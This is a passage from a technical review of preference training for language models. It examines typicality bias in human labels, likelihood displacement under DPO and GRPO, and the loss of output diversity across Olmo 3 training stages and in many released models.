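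The comparisons are closer to what a ranking loss uses, since both responses answer the same prompt. The researchers correlated the difference between the two responses' automatic scores with the difference people reported. The six reward models had an average correlation of 0.20 over all 500 pairs and 0.09 over the 300 pairs that annotators most often called similar. The correlation also fell from 0.239 to 0.179 for GPT-4o's scores of overall quality, and from 0.431 to 0.246 for the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

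Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated on responses of similar quality, but some of the drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. If a group of responses is equally good, the remaining differences in their average ratings depend on which 25 people happened to rate them, which no score can predict. For training, the harmful error would be a large reward gap between two equally good responses, because the factor 1/β magnifies it. Jiang and colleagues say that reward models produce such gaps, but their correlations do not test this, because a correlation does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. The figure of 0.20 for all pairs is more informative, because it is low even though many of those pairs did differ in quality.

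Among the 30 responses that divided annotators most, as measured by entropy, the correlation for reward models was −0.073. The researchers describe this loss of agreement as consistent across several measures of disagreement, but their tables contain exceptions. For the 30 responses where the fewest annotators chose the most common rating, the correlation is 0.378, higher than for the full set. With only 30 responses, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2.

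### What decides the label when merit is equal

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators favour familiar text when choosing between equally good outputs, which it calls typicality bias. If they chose at random, no type of output would win more often than another over many prompts. The bias would follow from well-known findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. As a remedy, the paper proposes the prompting method it is named after.

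To measure the bias, they needed a number for how typical a text is, and they used its log probability under a base model, which has learned to predict large amounts of text but has had no preference training. They then wrote the reward that people's choices imply as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real merit of the output and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, typicality has no effect on the label.

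The test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and for helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts which response has the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in average log probability per token. *Verbalized Sampling* reports these estimates, with standard errors of about 0.07 for α:

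| Base model | α | Odds of winning, per standard deviation of typicality | Change in the chance of winning, from one standard deviation below the mean to one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | × 1.42 | +17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | × 1.47 | +19 points |

When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α was between 0.46 and 0.49.

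These results show that typical responses win more often among equally correct ones, but the responses may still have differed in other respects. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable under a base model and more useful, in which case α partly measures quality. This problem is worse in the paper's second test, which did not match pairs on quality at all. On four preference datasets, one of them labelled by GPT-4, five base models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs.

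### How typicality bias sharpens a distribution

With a KL penalty, the optimal model is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Putting in the biased reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp(α log π_ref(y)/β)

The last factor equals π_ref(y) to the power α/β, so the expression simplifies to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Outputs of equal merit have the same r_true factor, so it cancels in the ratios of their probabilities. Each ratio at the optimum is therefore the reference model's ratio raised to the power γ. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions, as it does when a program gives all correct answers the same reward. With the bias, γ is above 1, and outputs that were more likely under the reference model become more likely still relative to the others.

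In the five-output example, A, B and C are acceptable, with reference probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15. Suppose that they are equally good, that each is one token long, and that α is 0.57. The next table gives each output's share of the acceptable mass.

| | γ | A | B | C | Effective number of acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.80 |
| Bias, β = 1 | 1.57 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 2.58 |
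| Bias, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 1.48 |

For longer outputs, the estimate of α can't be used in the formula unchanged, because the regression used the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole output. For an output of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so α must be divided by 100, and γ at β = 0.1 is only about 1.06.

The effect can still be large, because long texts differ greatly in total log probability. A response that is one standard deviation more typical than an equally correct one has 1.42 times the odds of being preferred. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises this factor to the tenth power, which favours the more typical response by a factor of about 33, on top of any advantage it had in the reference model.

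The derivation also treats the base model and the reference model as the same. In practice the reference is usually the model after SFT, so the bias would be towards text that is likely under the base model, which may not be the most likely text under the SFT model.

### Indifference, noise and disagreement

Suppose 25 people compare two jokes and vote 13 to 12. They may all find the jokes equally funny and have picked one because they had to. One joke may be better, but by so little that many people misjudged it. Or one joke may be a pun, which about half of them love and the rest dislike. The votes are the same in all three cases, but the model should be trained differently in each.

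| Explanation | If the same people voted again | If many more people voted | What training should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Many would switch | The vote would stay near even | Keep both outputs |
| Noise | Some would switch | The better output would pull ahead | Favour the better output |
| Disagreement between groups | Few would switch | The split would match the sizes of the groups | Keep both, or adapt to the user |

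A shared bias makes these differences harder to detect. If people find two outputs equally good but slightly prefer familiar wording, the more familiar output will win more clearly as more people vote, just as a better output would.

An option to declare a tie helps to identify indifference, but only partly. The wording in Infinity-Chat covers both "similar" and "hard to tell", so a person who sees no difference and a person who is unsure give the same answer. One of the paper's measures mixes the cases further. It defines disagreement on a pair as

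1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the tie votes) / all votes

If all 25 people call the responses similar, the result is 0.5. If 12 prefer one response, 12 prefer the other and one calls them similar, it is also 0.5. A set of pairs that score high on this measure can therefore include both pairs that everyone calls similar and pairs where people are split almost evenly over which response is better. The entropy of the votes separates these two examples, since it is zero in the first and high in the second.

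To tell noise from stable disagreement, researchers would need the same people to judge the same pair again, or enough judgements from each person to find groups with consistent tastes. Infinity-Chat has about 14 judgements per annotator, which is very few for finding such groups. Its 25 votes per item show that people disagree, but not how much of that disagreement is noise.

### From labels to trained models

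Annotation studies describe the training data, so they can show that some pairs in a dataset have a labelled winner despite equal scores, or that typical text wins more often than its correctness explains. They cannot establish how much training lowers the probability of the losing outputs, because that also depends on β, the network and how labels from different prompts combine.

Two datasets with the same tie rate could therefore have quite different effects, depending on whether annotators labelled the tied pairs at random or favoured the more typical output. Measuring those effects requires training models on datasets that differ only in their labels, with everything else held fixed.

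## Controlled training experiments: where the probability goes

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the pairs, train a model on them and record the probabilities of particular outputs along the way.

### One prompt and one-token answers

In each run, Razin and colleagues used a dataset of a single prompt with one pair of one-token answers. The prompt asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and the answer is a word such as "Yes", "No" or "Never". After a brief SFT phase, they trained three models from 2024 with DPO for 100 steps at β = 0.1. They did ten runs per pair, each with a randomly chosen prompt, and excluded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

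The table gives averages over the remaining runs. A dot marks a space before the word, which makes it a different token.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token between any two steps | Chosen token's gain from the start to step 100 | Other tokens that gained most by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 | ·Yes (0.60), ·yes (0.13) |
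| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | among the top three gainers in only 1 of 8 runs | ·No (0.44), ·no (0.40) |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 | ·Yes (0.19), ·yes (0.03) |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 | no (0.02), ·No (0.01) |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | never among the top three gainers | ·yes (0.69), yes (0.26) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 | sure (0.01) |

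The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 from its peak. In four of the six rows, the token was still more likely after 100 steps than before training. The paper defines likelihood displacement as a fall from the start of training to the end, so only the other two rows could qualify.

In those two rows, nearly all the probability ended up on other spellings of the chosen word, so a reader would hardly notice the change. But five steps into the OLMo runs that preferred "No" to "Never", the token "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average, and it was among the top gainers in all eight runs. By step 25, "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90. Displacement was therefore catastrophic before it became benign. The early phase may matter more in practice, because ordinary training goes through each pair only once or a few times.

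Earlier explanations attributed the fall to large datasets, long outputs or the SFT phase. The fall also occurs with a single pair of one-token answers, so neither large datasets nor long outputs are necessary for it. To test the role of SFT, the researchers repeated the experiment on base models without it, and the chosen token's probability still fell by between 0.10 and 0.99. They also tried IPO at a tenth of the learning rate. In OLMo, the probability of "Yes" again rose by 0.50 by step 25 when "No" was the chosen token, but in Gemma the chosen token's probability never fell by more than 0.03.

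### Refusals that became compliance

Harm from displacement is easier to judge when every output belongs to one of two clear classes. Razin and colleagues therefore trained models to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 such prompts. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the two responses when both were of the same kind.

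Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and the label ranked one acceptable output below another. After one pass of DPO over the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The acceptable mass on these prompts therefore more than halved for Llama, although no label favoured compliance over refusal.

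The researchers then tried three changes. They added an SFT term for the chosen response. They kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES score, which measures how similarly the model represents two outputs. And they replaced the model's own responses with "gold" pairs, in which a refusal written by another model is preferred to a non-refusal. The middle columns show the average change in the log probability of chosen responses over the training sets.

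| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell to 54.8% (Gemma) and 33.4% (Llama) |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on pairs with low CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Training on the filtered data also made the chosen refusals much less likely, but the models refused more often. The lost probability must have gone to other refusals, so this displacement was benign. Someone who monitored only the chosen responses would have expected filtering to do harm and ranked it below the SFT term.

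The numbers are large because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. For a 100-token refusal, a fall of 27.7 means that each token has become about 24 per cent less likely on average.

Two confounds complicate the comparison between the arms. About 370 prompts were available for training, so the filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. None of the four arms used an equally small random sample, so part of the benefit could come from training on less data. The paper reports similar results when up to 15 per cent of the pairs were kept and falling refusal rates beyond that, which is consistent with a benefit from either the filtering or the smaller dataset. Still, the chosen responses lost more than half as much log probability as in the full run, so the models had clearly changed. The gold arm also used a learning rate five times lower. For the original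 data, the researchers had picked the highest rate at which training remained stable, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

Another experiment in the same paper tests the CHES score more directly. The researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by score and trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. Chosen responses lost more log probability in groups with higher scores, but gained some in the lowest group. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the drop in log probability. But pairs with high scores tend to have long rejected responses, and the researchers did not test the difference in length as a separate predictor.

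### What later experiments added

The basic finding also holds in newer models. Nvidia's developers saw the probability of the chosen responses fall when they trained Nemotron-4. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both compared outputs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and uses the refusal experiment to illustrate it.

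In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, so outputs outside the recorded pairs must have gained probability. Cho and colleagues suspect that some of it went to irrelevant text, but some could also have gone to good paraphrases of the chosen responses. The fall in the pairs' probability does not show how much went to each.

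In another small Qwen model, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, found the same rise and fall as in the one-token runs. The chosen outputs slowly gained probability and then lost it, while the rejected outputs fell throughout. The paper explains the turning point with a formula for one small DPO step, in which the chosen output's probability changes in proportion to

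‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

Here g_c is the gradient of the chosen output's log probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and g_r is the same for the rejected output. If g_c is (1, 0) and g_r is (0.5, 1), the expression equals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the chosen output's probability rises. If g_r is instead (2, 1), it equals 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability falls. The chosen output's probability therefore falls when pushing down the rejected output lowers it by more than the direct push raises it. In the experiment, the measured value of the expression was positive at first and later became negative.

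Jian and colleagues also conclude that the chosen output's probability always changes more favourably than the rejected one's. This is true of relative changes but not always of absolute ones. If the chosen output's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and the rejected one's from 0.10 to 0.08, the ratio between them rises from 4 to 4.5, but the chosen output loses twice as much probability.

### Related and unrelated outputs

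Most experiments record the probability of only the two compared outputs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added two more responses for each of 64 prompts. One was a paraphrase of the chosen response, which they wrote by changing words and punctuation. The other was an independent response that differed from both compared responses in meaning and style.

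The first experiment took a single training step on one pair at a time, starting from the same model each time. The chosen response and the paraphrase became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the probability of the independent response barely changed. This last result agrees with the formula for independent scores, in which the drift of an uncompared output depends on the difference between the probabilities of the two compared outputs. For long texts, both probabilities are close to zero, so the expected drift is small.

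When the researchers instead took one step on all 64 pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely. A step on any one pair alone would have made its chosen response more likely, so the drop must come from combining the pairs. Kim and colleagues attribute it to similarities in meaning, which cause a change in the probability of one prompt's response to also affect related responses to other prompts. But the combined update sums 64 gradients, so it is much larger than the single-pair updates, which may explain some of the difference.

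These results are consistent with the one-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues. In those experiments and in the runs by Jian and colleagues, the probability of the chosen output usually rose before it fell, and a test that stops after one step cannot detect a later fall. A good output can thus lose probability through long training on one similar pair or brief training on many pairs.

An output can also gain probability without being a paraphrase of a chosen output. Jian and colleagues asked their model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They trained it to prefer five correct answers to five wrong ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer before training. The correct answers became more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely, as the squeezing effect would lead us to expect for an output that is already likely. The experiment covers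 only one question, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how often it happens.

### Good responses that lost a comparison

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, measured how DPO changes the probability of good rejected responses. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scores responses from 1 to 10, then computed the average log probability of rejected test-set responses with scores of at least 5. It was substantially lower than before training. The model had not trained on these responses, so it had learned something general that lowered their probability.

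A score of 5 is a low threshold for calling a response good. The measurement also doesn't show whether the chosen responses lost probability too, or whether poor rejected responses lost more than good ones, as they would under a useful training method. It does confirm that good rejected responses lose probability in a model of ordinary size trained on ordinary data.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by relabelling the data, turning each pair into two. Suppose the chosen response scored 9 and the rejected one 8. In one copy, the prompt asks for a score of 9 and the chosen response is still preferred. In the other, the prompt asks for a score of 8 and the rejected response is preferred instead. After training, every user prompt asks for a score of 10.

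With this data, the log probability of the good rejected responses ended only slightly below its original value. The model also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares its responses with those of a fixed baseline model and the score corrects for length.

| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20.9% | 24.3 |
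| DPO on the original data | 21.5% | 21.9 |
| DPO on relabelled data | 31.2% | 30.1 |
| DPO on relabelled data, half of the prompts | 29.6% | 26.9 |

The last row has as many pairs as the original dataset, so the gain does not come merely from having more pairs. It does not come merely from prompting for a high score either, because the model trained on the original data reached only 24.4 per cent when prompted for a 10. Results were less uniform on academic tests, where the relabelled data gave a higher average than the original data for four of five models but a slightly lower one for Mistral-7B.

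It is less clear that users would see the losing responses that relabelling preserves. In the paper's small example, the optimal model always writes the better response when the prompt asks for a score of 9 and always writes the other when it asks for an 8. Someone who always asks for the highest score may therefore get no more variety than before.

### Is the fall expected, and is it harmless?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, attribute the fall to how developers choose the reference model. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model, and the average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples cannot rise above zero. An output that won its comparison can still gain probability while this average falls, as the five-output example showed. The argument therefore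 holds only if the chosen outputs are typical of the reference model's outputs, rather than a better selection from them.

The experiments by Razin and colleagues only partly support this explanation. With gold pairs, whose refusals came from other models, the chosen responses gained probability, as expected if they were not typical of the reference model. But chosen tokens also lost probability in base models that had no SFT phase. Even an expected fall may be harmful, because the average over chosen outputs does not show which other outputs gain probability. In the refusal experiment, the fall was harmful with the full data and harmless with the filtered data.

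Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that a moderate fall in the probability of the better responses can be useful. They found that raising this probability further does not necessarily improve a model and can make it worse. In their experiments, a slightly lower probability went with more varied outputs and better results on new tasks, while a higher one went with better recall of facts. They also identified two signs that training has gone too far. The first is falling entropy among the most likely next tokens, which means the model is settling on a few of them. The second is a fall in the total probability of the most likely tokens, which means the model is picking unlikely ones more often. These correspond roughly to a loss of spread and a loss of acceptable mass.

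The strongest case for harmlessness comes from data in which even the chosen response is poor. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses from two weaker models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. SFT on such weak responses can make the stronger model worse, but preference training on the pairs improved it. Over eleven benchmarks, the resulting model matched Tülu 3, an open model that started from the same base and learned from much stronger supervisors.

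If the chosen response is worse than what the model would write on its own, its probability ought to fall. In the five-output example, suppose the chosen response D is bad and the rejected response E is worse. Training that moves probability from both to A, B and C counts as displacement, but those outputs are better than D. Adding an SFT term would be a mistake here because it would raise D's probability. The term protected the refusals in one experiment, but it could undo the benefit of training on weak pairs in another. The benchmarks measure quality, though, not how training on weak pairs affects the spread of probability among good answers.

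Results from Cho and colleagues support the same conclusion on a smaller scale. In separate runs on the full dataset, their Qwen model scored 23.0 on a test of following checkable instructions after SFT alone and 25.3 after DPO. DPO can therefore improve a model, even though it lowered the probability of chosen responses in their tracked run. Three conditions were important to the harm in the refusal experiment: the chosen outputs were already good, most rejected outputs were also good, and bad outputs had enough probability to gain more.

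### Correct answers in group-relative training

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that correct responses gained little probability during group-relative training (GRPO), and that some lost probability, even though the training penalizes only answers that a program has marked as wrong. They attribute this to penalizing every token in a wrong response equally. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps, and lowering their probability also lowers that of correct solutions with similar steps. When the researchers weakened the penalty on the tokens responsible, models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters became better at mathematics.

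Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B either only by rewarding correct answers or only by penalising wrong ones. Rewards alone improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k. Penalties alone improved pass@k for every k up to 256 and often matched or beat GRPO.

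The two halves behave so differently that the cause must be how training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples and then applies it. Their exact gradients are the same in any network, because the probabilities of correct and wrong answers add up to one, so raising the total for correct answers is the same as lowering the total for wrong ones.

A small calculation shows how sampling could do this. Suppose two correct answers, A and B, each have a probability of 0.3 and a wrong answer has 0.4. A group of ten samples happens to contain A four times, B twice and the wrong answer four times. With independent scores and η = 1, one step gives:

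| Training signal | A | B | Wrong answer | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 1.00 |
| Reward correct answers only | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.316 | 1.22 |
| Subtract the group average, as in group-relative training | 0.355 | 0.328 | 0.317 | 1.08 |
| Penalise wrong answers only | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.317 | 1.00 |

The wrong answer loses almost the same amount in all three cases. With rewards for correct answers, A gains more than B only because it was sampled more often, which is the sampling drift described earlier. A penalty on wrong answers does not depend on which correct answers were in the group, so A and B gain equally. The penalty does not prevent all narrowing, because A would still gain more if it started out more likely than B, as it does under the exact gradient.

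The studies also used different measures. Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of particular correct responses, while Zhu and colleagues measured pass@k, which can improve even when a particular correct response becomes less likely. Such a fall would be benign displacement, but the gains from Deng and colleagues' method suggest that the fall in their models was not entirely harmless. Their models were also smaller than those of Zhu and colleagues and may have had fewer good alternatives to which probability could shift.

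A penalty moves probability mainly to outputs that are already likely, so it helps little when the correct answer is unlikely. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.05 and two wrong answers have 0.60 and 0.35. If every sample in a group is the more common wrong answer, GRPO changes nothing, since all advantages are zero. A pure penalty with η = 1 lowers that answer from 0.60 to 0.42, but it raises the other wrong answer from 0.35 to 0.52 and the correct one only from 0.05 to 0.055.

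## Measurements of released models: how much variety is lost and when

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, that reinforcement learning from human feedback left a model's outputs less varied than SFT did. Some developers now publish a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, so researchers can sample from each one and see when variety disappears. Most of these studies compare samples without tracking the probabilities of chosen and rejected outputs, so they can show how much variety a stage removes but not which of the mechanisms described above removed it.

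### Olmo 3 after each stage

Karouzos and colleagues sampled from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which all descend from one base model. Besides the base model itself, there are three lines:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs came next, followed by a form of GRPO without a KL penalty.
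- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, trained with different rewards.

The 15 tasks range from summaries, programs and mathematics to stories and contested questions. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 outputs and discarded any reasoning text, so they compared only final answers. They used four measures:

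- semantic distance, which is how far apart the answers are in meaning, on average over all pairs (0 if they all mean the same)
- the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16
- lexical variety, the number of different word sequences, adjusted for length
- logical variety, based on a classifier that judges whether answers imply or contradict one another.

The next table shows how semantic distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level and averaged over the 15 tasks.

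| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models, which means that sixteen answers from a final model are only as varied as fewer than two completely different answers. Sampling settings explain little of this drop. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, but the lower setting reduced its semantic distance by only 11 per cent.

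The answers became similar in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, the final Think model's lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct phrases would have shown a large gain in variety.

Answers can also be semantically close and still disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the semantic distance between Think's answers was 78 per cent lower than the base model's, yet the answers still contradicted each other more often than they implied each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several defensible positions or was merely inconsistent.

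They also tested whether Think's answers are alike because the model reasons first. They made the Think models skip their reasoning and concluded that this did not restore variety on any task. Most of their figures support this, but on TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning doubled the final Think model's semantic distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating a human-written reference in 12.5 per cent of comparisons, down from 38.2, so much of the recovered variety may consist of poor summaries.

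### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance on six tasks whose answers a program can check, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones. The first measurement can fall just because the model gives fewer wrong answers, but if the second falls too, the correct answers have become more alike.

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in variety among correct outputs divided by the fall among all outputs, calculated here from the published averages.

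| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Share of the fall that persists among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
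| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary gives 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval, so the ordering is the same. It gives 38 per cent for MBPP, but this is probably the share due to removed errors, because the published averages imply 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think.

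Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was therefore among wrong programs, so losing it did no harm, whereas almost none of the variety lost on IFEval was among wrong responses. An IFEval prompt might ask for a text of a certain length that avoids a certain word, and a very large number of different texts would satisfy it. Acceptable mass and spread differ most on prompts like this, and the spread on IFEval narrowed sharply.

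These shares are approximate because the two models are compared on different sets of prompts. The variety of correct outputs is defined only when at least two of the 16 outputs are correct, which happens less often for the base model, and presumably on easier problems. This mismatch is greatest on HumanEval, where the base model rarely wrote a working program.

The narrowing also appears in pass@k. On MBPP, Instruct solved 37.8 per cent of the problems with one sample, compared with 23.9 for the base model. With 16 samples it solved 53.2 per cent, slightly below the base model's 54.0. Training made the model more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve in several attempts. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, pass@16 fell from 28.5 per cent for the base model to 19.6 for Instruct.

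Karouzos and colleagues also argue that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. At about 49 per cent accuracy on MATH-Algebra, an RL-Zero model gained 15 points from voting, while Think without its reasoning gained 7 and had half as much variety among its correct solutions. But voting counts only the final answer, so different routes to the same correct number do not help. Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered, and a model that varies its correct solutions may also vary its mistakes.

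### Quality rose as variety fell

A judge model, gpt-4.1-mini, preferred the stories of the final Think and Instruct models to those of the base model in 97.3 per cent of comparisons, but the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines. The RL-Zero models' stories were about as varied as the base model's and won about half of their comparisons with them.

Because the judge reads only one story from each model at a time, these win rates contain no information about spread.

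The effects of DPO on the Instruct line differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | Variety lost at the DPO stage, in points of the base level | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 53 | 20.0% | 95.4% |
| XSum summaries | 44 | 52.0% | 94.4% |
| TL;DR summaries | 19 | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| PRISM (contested values) | 11 | 84.0% | 93.1% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 9 | 93.1% | 96.9% |

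The judge compared summaries with a reference summary, and outputs for the other two tasks with the base model's output. DPO reduced variety most on the two news datasets, where it also improved quality most, and one could reasonably accept that trade-off for news summaries. On TL;DR it removed 19 points of variety without improving quality. On GSM8K it raised variety by 21 points and accuracy from 73 to 77 per cent, but the reinforcement learning that followed removed 37 points of variety.

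The high variety of RL-Zero does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless either, because most of these models changed little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, and the theory predicts little drift between correct answers while accuracy stays the same. One model did change a great deal on one task, HumanEval. After longer training with a programming reward, it solved 66.5 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, up from 1.6 per cent. Its correct programs were less varied in meaning than the base model's few correct ones (0.124 compared with 0.168 on a measure designed for code), but almost as varied in structure.

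### Can the ranking stage be blamed?

In the Think line, 62 of the 66 points lost before reinforcement learning were lost during SFT, which uses no ranking loss. The Instruct line lost 23 points during DPO. Preference training therefore caused part of the loss of variety in the Instruct line, but it was not the main cause of the loss before reinforcement learning in the Think line.

The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, when variety had already fallen to 38 per cent of the base level. This second round of SFT, on broader data, raised variety to 62 per cent, and DPO then reduced it to 39 per cent. Other models do not go through this sequence, so the 23-point drop under DPO may not carry over to them.

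Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the breadth of the SFT data. Their evidence fits this, but the design cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The two DPO stages began from different models and used different pairs. Instruct's pairs had reasoning switched off and included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT. No version of Olmo 3 was trained on the chosen responses through SFT alone, which would show how much narrowing comes from imitating those responses and how much from making the rejected ones less likely. They sometimes say only that the location of the collapse varies with the data, but in their abstract they conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse, which this design cannot establish.

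The researchers suggest that DPO had little effect in Think because the chosen and rejected responses were both close to what the model already wrote, which made the gradients small, though they did not measure the gradients. It is also possible that Think had reached a floor, since both lines finish at almost the same level.

Even the loss of variety during SFT may come partly, and indirectly, from preference training. Models that had already been through post-training wrote the SFT examples. If those models had lost variety, SFT would pass that loss on to the student model, because it trains the student to reproduce the distribution of its examples. A stage-by-stage study of the student cannot detect this.

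### Repetition within and between models

Jiang and colleagues also used Infinity-Chat, the collection of open-ended requests whose human ratings appeared earlier, to measure repetition. They tested more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. They turned the answers into vectors and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same request. This average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

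Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs were about different subjects. Fifty people describing the same phone case would also use many of the same words. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the random pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Without human answers to the same requests, the survey cannot show how much of the similarity is excessive.

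Making the sampling more random helped only a little. The researchers doubled the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which keeps the text coherent by excluding tokens much less likely than the most likely one. Even so, 61 per cent of the similarities were above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver. Two Qwen models produced word-for-word identical mottos for a social media page. One company's preference data cannot easily explain why models from several companies use the same metaphor. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but developers do not publish enough detail to test either.

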